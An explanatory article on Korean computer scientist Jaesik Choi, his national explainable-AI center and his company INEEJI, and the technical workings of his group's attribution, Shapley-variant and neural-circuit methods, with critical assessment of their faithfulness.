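# Jaesik Choi on explainable AI and trustworthy AI in Korea

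## Who is Jaesik Choi, and what have the Explainable AI Center and INEEJI done?

Jaesik Choi (최재식) is a computer scientist at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, South Korea. He works on explainable AI (XAI), the study of methods that show people why an AI system produced a given output. Since July 2017 he has directed the Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center, which South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT funds. Since January 2019 he has also run INEEJI, a company he founded that sells forecasting and control software to factories. Choi also lists membership of the National AI Strategy Committee since November 2025 on a personal web page.

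Choi's work matters to the Korean debate because he studies explainable AI, sells it and advises the government on it. These roles give him unusual practical knowledge, but also a commercial interest in the debate's outcome. Korean policy counts explainability among the requirements of "trustworthy AI", along with safety, transparency, robustness and fairness, and the country's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026. A government can only demand explanations that someone knows how to produce, and the ministry has paid Choi's center for almost a decade to work out how.

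### Why a neural network needs explaining

A deep neural network consists of many layers of units that each do simple arithmetic. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ produces f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where f is the fixed function, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The first layer receives the raw data (pixels, words, sensor readings) and the last layer gives the answer. Training sets the weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's output with the right answer on many examples, and each time shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

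An engineer can print out every weight in a large network, but there are millions or billions of them, and a single weight means nothing on its own. One unit may respond to several unrelated things, and a concept such as "wheel" may be spread over many units. The functions between the layers also make the effect of one input depend on the values of the others, so there is no fixed answer to how much one sensor counts. Such a model is usually called a black box because it is hard to interpret, even though its contents are visible.

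One approach is to build a model that people can read from the start. A bank might use a scorecard that adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 35 for a missed payment. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from what the model does. The drawback is that the model has to stay simple, and simple models usually do much worse on images or speech. The other approach, post-hoc explanation, leaves the trained network alone and computes an explanation afterwards. Its most common form is attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output.

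A post-hoc explanation is a separate calculation about a model's output, and it can be wrong. Suppose a furnace alarm sounds when either of two thermometers reads too high, and both do. A crude attribution method removes one reading at a time and measures how much the output changes. The alarm still sounds whichever reading is removed, so both thermometers score zero, although together they are the whole reason for the alarm. This explanation lacks faithfulness, the technical term for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, as opposed to how convincing it looks. An unfaithful explanation is arguably worse than none, since a doctor or a plant operator may act on it.

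### From Illinois to KAIST

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Choi earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Seoul National University in 2004 and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in May 2012, under Eyal Amir. His thesis, *Lifted Inference for Relational Hybrid Models*, dealt with probabilistic models and had little to do with neural networks. In a probabilistic model, the computer works out how likely some facts are given others, and the thesis dealt with how to do this when the model contains a very large number of similar objects.

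One example, from Choi's work with Wen Pu and Amir, is the rule that if A and B are friends, and B and C are friends, then A and C are friends, with a weight of 0.3. In a group of 100 people, that rule applies to nearly a million ordered triples. Ordinary inference handles each triple separately. Lifted inference treats people as interchangeable if the model has the same information about them, and does the calculation once for the group. "Hybrid" in the thesis title refers to models that mix yes-or-no facts with continuous quantities such as temperatures or prices. With Abner Guzman-Rivera and Amir, Choi applied the same idea to the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

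Nearly all of Choi's later work involves sensor data and quantities that change over time. After about half a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, he joined UNIST, a science and technology university in the industrial city of Ulsan, as an assistant professor in July 2013. In 2016, he, Yunseong Hwang and Anh Tong published a system that examines several related time series and writes a readable report on them. His interest in explanation therefore predates the center and began with models that people could read.

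Choi moved to KAIST's graduate school of AI in September 2019, became a full professor in September 2024, and has held an endowed chair since March 2025. He also co-wrote a short 2019 article on explainable AI in *Science Robotics* with David Gunning and four others. The article won a Frontiers of Science Award from the International Congress of Basic Science in 2025.

### The center and its two phases

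The science ministry chose UNIST in 2017 to lead a national project on explainable AI and put Choi in charge. R&D World's *UNIST Embarks on Developing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which carries the university's announcement, gives the budget as 15 billion won over up to five years. The partners were Severance Hospital in the Yonsei University Health System, KAIST, Korea University and the company AItrics. The city of Ulsan promised another 400 million won over four years, hoping that forecasts of raw material prices would help local importers such as Hyundai Heavy Industries and SK Energy.

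The announcement said that medicine and finance most needed greater transparency, because systems that cannot explain their decisions had made slow progress where reliability matters. It was also very optimistic, predicting that doctors would "soon" be able to detect pancreatic cancer and Alzheimer's disease early from records and brain images, and that traders would be able to predict share prices. Later projects look narrower and more believable. According to KAIST, one of them predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients and shows physicians which risk factors they can still change.

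Choi's 2025 slides, *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, date the center's first phase from July 2017 to December 2021. Under the plan, hospitals and financial firms supplied data and judged whether the explanations were usable, companies said what technology they needed, and the center passed algorithms back to them and released software to everyone else. Choi counts 87 papers at leading AI conferences, 45 journal papers, 44 open-source projects and 11 industrial projects from this phase, with applications ranging from credit rating to monitoring intensive-care patients. He also lists 37 patents and 2 patent registrations. These figures are good evidence that a sizeable research group formed and kept working, but they don't measure whether the explanations helped doctors or credit officers make better decisions.

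The second phase began in April 2022 and ends in December 2026, after 57 months. The government put 45 billion won (32.6 million US dollars, at Choi's conversion) into it. Choi's own project in the same 57 months, the "Plug and Play" platform, has a budget of 13 billion won and is meant to let non-experts apply explanation methods to their own models. The 13 billion won is most likely part of the 45 billion, a little under 30 percent of it. Neither sum includes the 15 billion won of 2017.

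The second phase's output is less clear. After introducing that phase, Choi's slides give undated totals of 106 conference papers, 54 journal papers and 51 patent applications. They also list an international standard on explainability. Its proposal, which the slides credit to Jaeho Lee, dates from November 2020, well within the first phase, so the numbers may be running totals for the whole programme. If so, the second phase had added only 19 conference papers by 2025. If they cover the second phase alone, the center had become more productive.

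The standard may matter for longer than most of the papers. It sets out objectives and methods for explaining machine learning models, and it went to the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. Choi calls it the first international standard on explainable AI and says Korea initiated it.

The center's approach has also shifted. In *Welcome to XAIC*, the director's greeting on its website, Choi describes the goal as developing machine learning techniques "that produce explainable models" and combining these with good explanation techniques, so that users can understand AI systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them. That approach starts from models built to be readable, but much of his lab's current work is post-hoc. A project for the carmaker Hyundai seeks more accurate attribution for complex black-box models. One for Samsung corrects the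 pronunciation and rhythm of speech generators by changing the activity of their units, without retraining. The shift is understandable, because companies already have trained networks that work, and few would replace one with a weaker model to get a clearer explanation. But the value of the center's results now depends heavily on faithfulness, which a readable model would have provided automatically.

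Choi's slides show no third phase after December 2026, but the lab has other projects under way. The broadest, "AI Guardians", aims to make AI robust, controllable and unbiased. Explainability is not in its title or its three stated lines of research. Others continue the older work in a more applied form: an AI agent to assist professional weather forecasters, and financial models that account for changing regulations such as the Basel Accords on banking. KAIST does not describe any of these projects as the successor to the national programme.

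### INEEJI and the blast furnace

The company grew out of work in the same years, but in steel rather than medicine or finance. A blast furnace turns iron ore into molten iron, which steelmakers call hot metal. Operators cannot see inside, so they infer the furnace's state from sensors. They have to act early because a change in the fuel or air blast takes time to affect the iron. Mistakes are expensive. Asia Economy's *Robot Stands by the Blast Furnace, AI Sits in the Control Room*, a 2026 report on the Korean steelmaker POSCO, notes that a running furnace is hard to stop and that losses grow the longer a breakdown lasts.

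By 2017 Choi's group had built a deep learning system that estimated the temperature of the molten iron in POSCO's furnaces. If the system predicts that the iron will run too cold, the operator needs an explanation of which readings led to that prediction before deciding what to adjust.

POSCO gave Choi an appreciation award for the work in July 2017 and an innovation award in 2018. He was also a POSCO "steel professor" from August 2017 until July 2020. In June 2019 the trade and industry ministry named the smart blast furnace technology, which by then covered control as well as prediction, a national core technology. A month later, Choi reports, the World Economic Forum selected the joint project as a "Lighthouse Factory", its label for plants that lead in digital production. These honours are better evidence than a company's advertising, since POSCO ran the furnaces and could see whether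 the forecasts helped. But they don't show how large the benefit was, because Choi's list of honours gives no figures for forecast error, fuel saved or stoppages avoided.

Choi founded INEEJI in January 2019, while the POSCO work was at its height. *INEEJI Co., Ltd*, the company's exhibitor profile for the MWC Barcelona trade fair, describes software that forecasts industrial processes and helps control them, running either in the cloud or on the factory's own computers. A newer function lets operators ask questions about the process data in ordinary language. The software searches the records for earlier periods that resemble the present one, so the operator can see what happened then. These precedents are also a kind of explanation, and plant workers probably find them easier to use than a column of attribution scores.

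According to the profile, INEEJI's systems are installed in steel, cement, oil refining, petrochemical and battery plants, where they have improved efficiency, made quality steadier and lowered costs. The profile names no customers and gives no figures. In a 2025 interview, Asia Economy's *From Mass Production to the Era of AI-driven Ultra-Precision*, Choi said that INEEJI had helped SK Energy improve the quality of its diesel and KG Steel reduce variation in its cold-rolled sheet. Both are plausible uses for a forecasting system, but the article gives only the founder's account, without numbers, and quotes nobody from either company.

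Choi gave more detail in the interview about why he expects factories to buy. He argued that Korea can no longer compete on volume and has to rely on products that demand great precision. His example was ammonia, where a high-quality grade can cost up to 100 times as much as the bulk product. Small suppliers also risk losing their core technique when one skilled worker retires. Choi wants software to record that skill as data and pass it on. For firms that cannot afford their own AI staff, he suggested shared data platforms and cheap subscriptions.

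INEEJI raised 5.5 billion won in May 2022 and 11.1 billion won in December 2023, together somewhat more than the science ministry's budget for the first phase of the center. This funding reflects what investors expect the company to earn and is not evidence of what a refinery has saved. In March 2025 the science ministry recognised INEEJI's predictive explainable AI as a national strategic technology, and Choi says that INEEJI was the first AI company to receive this designation. The 2019 distinction came from another ministry and was for the blast furnace technology. The science ministry has also funded Choi's center since 2017, so its recognition of INEEJI is hardly independent.

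Measuring that saving would be difficult even with a customer's full cooperation. Edaily's *최재식 교수 "AI시대, 조직문화부터 인재전략 혁신해야"* (2026) reported on a lecture Choi gave to open a business forum on the island of Jeju in July 2026. He told managers there that adopting AI does not raise a company's productivity by itself, and that the company also has to change how it manages performance. If he is right, a plant that installs INEEJI's software and reorganises at the same time cannot credit the whole improvement to the software. A fair test would need a comparable production line that reorganised without the software.

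## How do Choi's methods explain a forecast or a classification?

The early forecasting models from Choi's group are readable, and a program can put them into English. Most of the group's later methods are post-hoc.

### Forecasts in plain sentences

Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues built an "automatic statistician", a program that searches for a good model of a data set and then writes a report on it (*Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, 2014). Choi and his students extended the idea from one time series to several.

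The models are Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves. A curve's values at any finite set of times follow a joint normal distribution. Each process has a mean, which the program sets to zero, and a kernel k(t, t′), which gives the covariance between the curve's values at times t and t′. The kernel determines which curves are likely. If k is high only when t and t′ are close together, the curve varies smoothly. If k is also high for times exactly a year apart, the curve has a yearly cycle.

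The program starts with five simple kernels, for noise, constants, straight lines, smooth curves and cycles. Adding two kernels describes the sum of two independent curves, such as a trend and a seasonal cycle. Multiplying two kernels combines their properties in one component. For example, the linear kernel is σ²(t − l)(t′ − l), where l is the time at which the line crosses zero. Multiplying a periodic kernel by this linear kernel keeps the repeating pattern but makes the typical size of the swings proportional to the distance between t and l. Because each simple kernel has a plain meaning, the program can describe the result in words as a cycle whose size grows steadily.

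To find a combination, the program starts from a model of pure noise. It fits the parameters of each one-step extension and keeps the extension with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, −2 log p(D|M) + |M| log |D|. The first term falls as model M fits data D better, and the second adds a penalty for each of the model's |M| free parameters. The program then extends the model it kept in the same way, up to a set depth.

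*The Automatic Statistician* (Hwang, Tong and Choi, 2015), the preprint of the 2016 system, describes a model in which several time series share one kernel, with a separate scale and offset for each. For six large American stocks in 2001, the shared model needed 18 parameters, compared with 49 for six separate models, and had a better criterion score. Sharing also improved the description. Most of the separate models treated the fall in prices after the September 11 attacks as ordinary drift, while the shared model, because it drew on several stocks at once, isolated the fall as a component limited to the weeks of the drop and recovery.

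The shared kernel alone was too rigid to forecast nine stocks well, so Hwang and colleagues also gave each series its own extra kernel. This version had the lowest forecast error on six of seven data sets. For the nine stocks, its error was 4.85, compared with 8.35 for separate models. But part of the gain in accuracy came from the extra kernel, a flexible mixture of waves with no simple description.

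*Discovering Latent Covariance Structures for Multiple Time Series* (Tong and Choi, 2017; final version 2019) removed that part. The model keeps a list of readable kernels and a yes-or-no table of which series uses which. The search replaces one kernel at a time and undoes the change if the criterion gets worse. Tong and Choi trained the model on the first 90 percent of each series and forecast the rest. Its error was lower than the 2016 system's on stocks, currencies and a mixed set of gold, oil, the Nasdaq index and the dollar index, but higher on house prices (4.37 against 3.17). These results suggest that a model can be readable without forecasting worse.

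The sentences still need to be read carefully. The report on the mixed set describes a component common to all four series as "periodic with a period of 1.4 years but with varying amplitude", with the amplitude growing linearly away from April 2017. The data cover only three years, or about two periods, so the cycle could easily be a coincidence. The component is common only in the sense that the series share a kernel, and their curves can still differ. Tong and Choi note that oil and the dollar often move in opposite directions despite their shared components.

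The approach is also slow. With 50 recordings of brain activity, Tong and Choi had to give up the search and choose from a fixed list of kernels. A short list of curve shapes also cannot describe a photograph, so Choi uses the post-hoc methods for photographs.

### Passing relevance backwards

*Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019), which Choi co-wrote, starts from an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique treats the network's score for the predicted class as "relevance" and passes it backward one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions (activation times weight), and the total stays the same at every layer. Each pixel's share at the input is its attribution.

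Very active units cause the problem because they often raise the activations of some units in the next layer and lower those of others. The very active units therefore receive large positive and large negative relevance, which cancel out. In the resulting heatmaps, red and blue pixels lie side by side all over the object.

Relative attributing propagation (RAP) uses the size of a contribution instead of its direction. At the last layer, it converts all relevance to absolute values and rescales them to preserve the total. To illustrate the later steps, suppose a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of +57, +3, −38 and −2 from four active units.

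1. RAP divides the relevance of 1 between the two positive contributors, giving them 0.95 and 0.05.
2. Negative contributions make up 40 of the 100 points of total influence, so RAP hands out an extra 0.4 to the negative contributors, giving them 0.38 and 0.02.
3. The scores now add up to 1.4. RAP removes the excess by subtracting 0.1 from every active unit, which leaves 0.85, −0.05, 0.28 and −0.08. These add up to 1 again.

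A common version of the older technique would give the same units 1.9, 0.1, −0.95 and −0.05. Under RAP, the unit that contributed −38 changes from strongly negative to clearly positive, and both weak units get negative scores. Repeating this through the network concentrates positive scores on the influential parts of the image and negative scores on the rest. A negative score in RAP therefore means "unimportant", not "evidence against", so the heatmap would not show a doctor which parts of a scan counted against a diagnosis.

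Nam and colleagues tested the method on two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with photographs from ImageNet and Pascal VOC. The outside-inside ratio compares the average relevance outside a box around the object with the average inside it. The other two scores treat the heatmap as an outline of the object and compare it with an outline made by people. One compares the two outlines pixel by pixel, and the other divides the area they share by the total area they cover.

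| Test | Network and images | RAP | Best other attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-inside ratio, positive scores only (lower is better) | VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.341 | 0.415 |
| Outside-inside ratio, positive scores only (lower is better) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.166 | 0.296 |
| Pixel accuracy | VGG-16, ImageNet | 79.2% | 76.8% |
| Pixel accuracy | VGG-16, Pascal VOC | 73.9% | 70.9% |
| Shared area of outlines | VGG-16, ImageNet | 62.2% | 58.1% |
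| Shared area of outlines | VGG-16, Pascal VOC | 55.6% | 49.8% |

RAP has the best score in every row, but all of these tests measure whether the heatmap finds the object, not whether the network used it. If a network recognised ships by the water around them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the water and score badly. In a test that comes closer to measuring faithfulness, Nam and colleagues blanked out up to 4,000 of the pixels with the most negative scores, 100 at a time. The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed with RAP's scores, but it fell quickly with those from the other methods that produce negative scores. So the pixels that RAP marks as unimportant seem to be unimportant, but the test doesn't show whether the red pixels were the reason for the decision.

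*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) raises a more serious objection to this family of methods. It tested eight techniques that pass a modified score backwards and found that seven give heatmaps that barely depend on the network's later layers, which decide between classes. On a picture of a cat and a dog, one widely used version of layer-wise relevance propagation produced almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

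When a method passes back only positive relevance, each layer multiplies the scores by a table of non-negative numbers. Each multiplication narrows the range of directions the result can take, so after enough layers almost any starting scores produce the same heatmap, differing only in overall strength. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They prove that in a wide enough network with one hidden layer and random weights, several of these methods approximately reproduce the input image. This would explain why such heatmaps look sensible even when the network has learned nothing. Zheng and colleagues suggest reading the heatmaps as pictures of the information the network took in, rather than as scores for each pixel.

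Neither paper tests RAP. Sixt and colleagues write that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding the problem. RAP does have negative scores, but it produces them by subtracting the same amount from every active unit, and it isn't obvious that this preserves information from the later layers. Nam and colleagues' published tests do not include the direct check, which would be to randomise the last layers of VGG-16 and see whether the RAP heatmap changes. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation* (2020), does address the confusion between classes. For a picture of a horse and rider, it compares the gradients for "horse" with those for "person" and removes the conflicting attributions before passing relevance back. Until someone runs the randomisation check, a RAP heatmap is better evidence of where the object is than of why the network classified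 it as it did.

### Typical patterns in sensor data

A heatmap over a photograph is useful partly because people can name what it highlights, such as a wheel, but a highlighted stretch of sensor readings usually has no name. Cho, Chang and colleagues therefore set out to show which patterns over time activate a network's units, without asking people to label any, in *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes* (2020). Their 2021 conference paper, again with Choi, explains these patterns using a few typical examples, called prototypes.

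*Understanding Learned Representations in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, 2024) describes a method that starts with a trained convolutional network, which classifies a series by sliding small filters along it. The method finds the moments when a unit is highly active and cuts out the stretch of input that corresponds to each one. It then picks prototypes from these stretches one by one, so that together they represent the whole collection well.

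Picking them requires a measure of how similar two stretches are, which is again a kernel. Cho and colleagues count two stretches as similar if they produce similar activations inside the network, rather than comparing the raw curves. In Chang's examples, this gives groups that each have a consistent shape, such as an M, and differ clearly from one another, while a standard kernel puts mismatched curves in the same group.

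The presentation supports this with plots, but it gives no scores and does not name the data sets, so it is weak evidence that the method works on sensor data in general. Prototypes also explain less than attribution does. They show an engineer what activates a unit, but not how much that unit affected a particular alarm.

### Dividing credit between overlapping inputs

A method that removes one input at a time fails on the furnace alarm with two thermometers. The standard remedy is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It treats the inputs as players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in set S are present. Each input's score is the amount it adds to v when the inputs join one by one, averaged over every possible order. The scores add up to the full output, a property called efficiency.

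For the alarm, v is 0 if neither thermometer reads high and 1 if one or both do. Whichever thermometer comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1/2. *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) shows that this sharing can rank inputs in the wrong order. In one of its examples, the output is the largest value in one group of inputs plus the largest value in another. The first group is 1, 1, 1 and 4, and the second is 6, 6, 6 and 7. The 7 gets a Shapley value of only 2.5, while the 4 gets 3.25, because the other inputs in the 7's group are almost as large and those in the 4's group are much smaller. Neural networks contain many operations of this kind, including layers that keep only the largest of several values.

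Chang and colleagues trace the problem to interactions. The interaction between inputs i and j, when the set T is already present, is

I(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

The interaction between two inputs is positive when they have a greater effect together than separately, and negative when their effects overlap. Choi and his coauthors prove that an input's Shapley value equals what it adds on its own plus a weighted sum of its interactions with the other inputs. Their rule, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), uses the same sum but replaces every negative interaction with zero.

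In the alarm example, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 and its weight is 1/2, so each thermometer's Shapley value is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, as before. API drops the interaction term and gives each thermometer 1. In the example with the two maximums, it gives the inputs their full 7 and 4.

API does not lower an input's score for having a substitute, so it correctly shows an operator which readings could have set off the alarm. However, the scores no longer add up to the output. The two thermometers score 2 in total for an output of 1, and ten identical ones would score 10. Nobody can use such scores to say that income accounted for 60 percent of a credit decision.

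API can also hide the effect of an input that cancels another. Suppose the alarm has one thermometer and a maintenance switch that silences it, and both are on. The Shapley value is 1/2 for the thermometer and −1/2 for the switch. API assigns them 1 and 0, so the switch appears to have had no effect even though it stopped the alarm. Chang and colleagues warn that removing negative interactions can misrepresent some variables when a fall in the output is itself meaningful, as in forecasting a quantity, so the warning matters for Choi's industrial forecasts.

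Chang and colleagues tested API on classifiers. They divided ImageNet photographs into 400 patches and added the patches in order of score until the network's output was almost the same as for the whole picture. This took 203 patches on average with API and 272 with KernelSHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values. It took 343 with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity as a blank input is gradually changed into the real one. On a negative film review, an estimate of the Shapley value picked out only "hardly be", while API picked out "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". KernelSHAP sometimes scored better in a related test. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because they estimate interactions using gradients instead of exact differences.

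*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), independently supports replacing the Shapley value when the aim is to rank inputs. It traces the problem to linearity, the rule that the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of their scores. Because of this rule, very different games can have identical scores. API also breaks linearity, because it sets negative numbers to zero. But Li and colleagues propose different replacements, so their result supports Chang and colleagues' criticism of the Shapley value more than it supports API.

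### From the laboratory to the loan desk

API takes about three minutes on a graphics processor to explain one photograph, which is far too slow for a bank that has to answer a customer immediately. Methods based on the Shapley value take a lot of computation, partly because a model can't simply run with an input missing. The software has to replace the missing input with stand-in values, called a baseline, and a reliable explanation may average over hundreds or thousands of baselines.

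Choi's group and the online bank KakaoBank found that most of these baselines are nearly redundant. According to AlphaGalileo's press release *KAIST-KakaoBank Speeds Up 'Explainable AI' by 11 Times*, their 2025 method arranges the model's outputs under all the baselines in a large table and picks a few baselines whose outputs can be used to approximate the rest. For a new customer, it finds a cluster of similar cases and reuses the weights it calculated for them. On standard data sets from areas such as finance and marketing, the method was on average 8.5 times faster than using every baseline, and up to 11 times faster.

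The method kept "up to" 93.5 percent of the original accuracy, which is its best result rather than its typical one. The worst result matters more to an applicant the bank has refused, but the release doesn't give it. The release also doesn't say that KakaoBank has begun using the method with customers.

A bank also has to decide which method to use. *PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the Plug and Play software, which automates that choice. The software traces the model's structure and looks up which explanation methods suit both the structure and the type of data. For decision trees on tabular data, the only suitable methods are KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. For an image network there are many more, including RAP. The software then tries different settings for each method and keeps those that score best.

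The software judges explanations by correctness (does the explanation match the model's behaviour?), continuity (do similar inputs get similar explanations?) and compactness (is it short?). Choi adds in his 2025 slides that the final ranking depends on how much weight the user gives each measure. This is convenient, but a user who cares mostly about compactness could end up with a neat explanation that is wrong. The software uses correctness by default when it tunes the settings, which is safer.

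Kim and colleagues tried it on a network that detects liver tumours in CT scans. Tuning moved more of the attribution onto the liver for most of the 14 methods, especially KernelSHAP and LIME, which suggests that many published heatmaps depend heavily on their settings. The test was fairly lenient, because it counted attribution to healthy liver as correct, as well as attribution to tumour. In a second trial, a network predicted acute kidney injury from 79 measurements on intensive-care patients. All four methods they compared ranked creatinine and a measure of kidney filtration, both known warning signs, among the top five inputs. That is reassuring about the network, but it can't prove that the explanations are faithful, since a network may also rely on things that no medical textbook mentions.

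They also surveyed 31 developers and researchers, who rated the automatic recommendations 4.13 out of 5. Of the 27 who had used explanation methods before, 48 percent said the methods were hard to find and apply, a problem the software clearly helps with. But 70 percent said they found the explanations hard to trust. A correctness score can help with trust only to the extent that it measures faithfulness.

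## How do Choi's methods find and change the parts of a network behind an output?

An engineer can test whether part of a network causes an output by changing that part and running the network again. Attribution methods score the inputs, but Choi's group has also run this kind of experiment on the units inside a network. The purpose is often practical, because if a few units produce a defect, weakening them takes much less computation than retraining the whole network.

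### Repairing an image generator

The early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which were the leading image generators until diffusion models overtook them. A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these images from real ones, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real.

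In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) studied three PGGAN generators trained to produce images of churches, celebrity faces and bedrooms. Many of the images had obvious defects, such as a transparent church or hair that merged into the background. The researchers judged 17 percent of the churches, 39 percent of the faces and 41 percent of the bedrooms to be defective. The discriminator was little help in finding the defective images because their scores overlapped with those of normal images.

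The method has four steps:

1. People label 2,000 generated images as normal or defective. A classifier then learns to distinguish normal, defective and real images.
2. Grad-CAM, an attribution method, marks the region of each defective image that led the classifier to call it defective.
3. For every unit in the generator, the software compares the places where the unit is most active with the marked region. The shared area divided by the total area, averaged over all the defective images, is the unit's defect score.
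4. When the generator makes an image, the software weakens the 20 percent of units with the highest defect scores in each of the early layers, up to the sixth, one layer after another.

The software multiplies the activation of each of these units by 0.9(1 − d), where d is the defect score rescaled to between 0 and 1. A unit with d = 0.5 keeps 45 percent of its activation, and a unit with d = 1 keeps none. A simpler version switched off 20 units in a single layer, but it could not remove some defects because several units often produced the same defect. Switching off more units removed more of the defect but also damaged the trees and the building.

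Tousi and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower score is better. They also tried an older method by David Bau and colleagues, which picks out the units most active in poor images.

| Images | Defective images, uncorrected | Older method | Layer-by-layer correction | Normal generated images |
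|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 46.95 | 40.66 | 23.96 | 22.37 |
| Faces | 36.16 | 44.37 | 34.71 | 29.80 |
| Bedrooms | 61.17 | 48.48 | 40.71 | 29.15 |

The corrected church images scored almost as well as normal ones, but the scores for faces hardly improved. Human raters, however, looked at 500 corrected images of each type and judged 96 percent of the faces, 96 percent of the bedrooms and 86 percent of the churches to be better than before. Only about half of the images in each group now passed as normal.

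Some corrections removed a person's glasses along with the defect in the background. Tousi and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned undesirable features, which would mean the method treated glasses as a defect. A high defect score therefore shows that a unit is active where the classifier detects a defect, and the classifier can be wrong. The gains were also small on a newer generator, StyleGAN2, where the FID for 100 defective images fell from 117.91 to 113.08.

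### From defects to variety

Diffusion models and the closely related flow models turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Choi's group has also found ways to change these models without retraining them, this time to produce more varied or unusual pictures rather than to reduce defects.

*Enhancing Creative Generation on Stable Diffusion-based Models* (2025), by Jiyeon Han, Dahee Kwon and colleagues, strengthens the low-frequency part of the activations in the model's shallow blocks. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and areas of colour rather than fine detail. The method aims to produce more inventive images for prompts such as "a creative building".

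In *Breaking the Lock-in*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) investigated why a model gives such similar pictures for one prompt even when the starting noise differs. They ran Stable Diffusion 3 from 100 random starts per prompt and compared the activations in one block. The model represents a picture as a grid of patches, and the average over all the patches was almost the same from every start. This average made up 51.2 percent of the signal's energy. The averages from different starts were most alike in the earliest steps, when the model settles the overall layout.

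Their remedy is to weaken the average during the first 15 to 20 percent of the process. It replaces each patch's activation h with

αμ + (h − μ),

where μ is the average over the patches and α is a number between 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose three patches have activations of 10, 12 and 8, so that μ is 10. With α = 0.3, they become 3, 5 and 1. The differences between the patches stay the same, but the part they have in common shrinks, so the starting noise has more influence on the layout.

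Kwon and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with ten images for each of 1,000 ImageNet class names. Recall, the share of the variety in real photographs that the generated images cover, rose from 0.26 to 0.65, while precision, a measure of realism, fell from 0.86 to 0.81. The Vendi score, roughly the effective number of different images in a set, rose from 1.7 to 2.3, so ten images still had little more variety than two distinct ones. Making the model follow the prompt less strictly, a standard technique, raised recall to 0.51 and gave a better FID. Recall also rose on two other models, FLUX.1-dev and SANA1.5.

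The 2025 method strengthens low frequencies, while the 2026 method weakens the average over a picture, which is its lowest (zero-frequency) component. The two methods have different aims and work on different blocks, so the results don't contradict each other. But an engineer can't assume that strengthening or weakening a component will have the same effect in another model.

### Circuits for single concepts

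Classifiers, like generators, often use many units for one job. Choi's 2025 slides include a method by Wonjoon Chang, Kwon and Choi that finds images that turn roughly the same units on and off. Its results suggested that a network had misclassified one French bulldog because the dog had long, thin legs like a saluki's. The method shows which images the network processes similarly, but not how a concept forms from one layer to the next.

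Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) trace those connections in *Granular Concept Circuits*. A circuit here is a set of connected units that together recognise one concept. KAIST's November 2025 press release, *How Does AI Think?*, gives the example of recognising a cat's ear, which requires units for outlines, triangles and fur colours to become active in sequence.

The search begins with one image and the units whose activation for that image is in the top 1 percent across all images. It moves forward through the network from each of these units, and two scores determine which units in the next layer belong to the same circuit.

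The neuron sensitivity score measures how much a unit in the next layer depends on the current unit. The software sets the current unit to zero and records how far the value of each unit in the next layer falls. Suppose three units go from 5, 4 and 2 to 2, 3 and 3. The falls are 3, 1 and −1. The software replaces the negative number with zero and divides each result by the total, which gives scores of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Only unusually high scores count, and a statistical rule for extreme values sets the threshold.

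The semantic flow score measures whether the two units respond to the same things. It is the share of the images that most activate the first unit that are also among those that most activate the second. If each set has 50 images and 20 appear in both, the score is 0.4. A connection's score must reach the average for its layer. This second condition removes links between units that affect each other strongly but have no visible concept in common.

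The search then repeats from each new unit until it finds no more connections. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits in the classifier ResNet-50, including one each for the sky, flags and a clock. For a peacock, one circuit began with general blue tones, then moved to blue scales and textured blue surfaces, and ended with blue patterns on decorative objects. The method can also compare images from different classes. It found a "wheel" circuit shared by tanks, minibuses and moving vans.

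Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by muting the units in them and measuring the drop in the network's output score, averaged over 100 random images. For comparison, they muted the same number of units chosen at random, and the same number from outside the circuits.

| Network | Nothing muted | Random units muted | Units outside circuits muted | Circuit units muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 16.12 | 6.41 |
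| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 14.58 | 6.18 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 19.93 | 12.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 15.88 | 12.95 |

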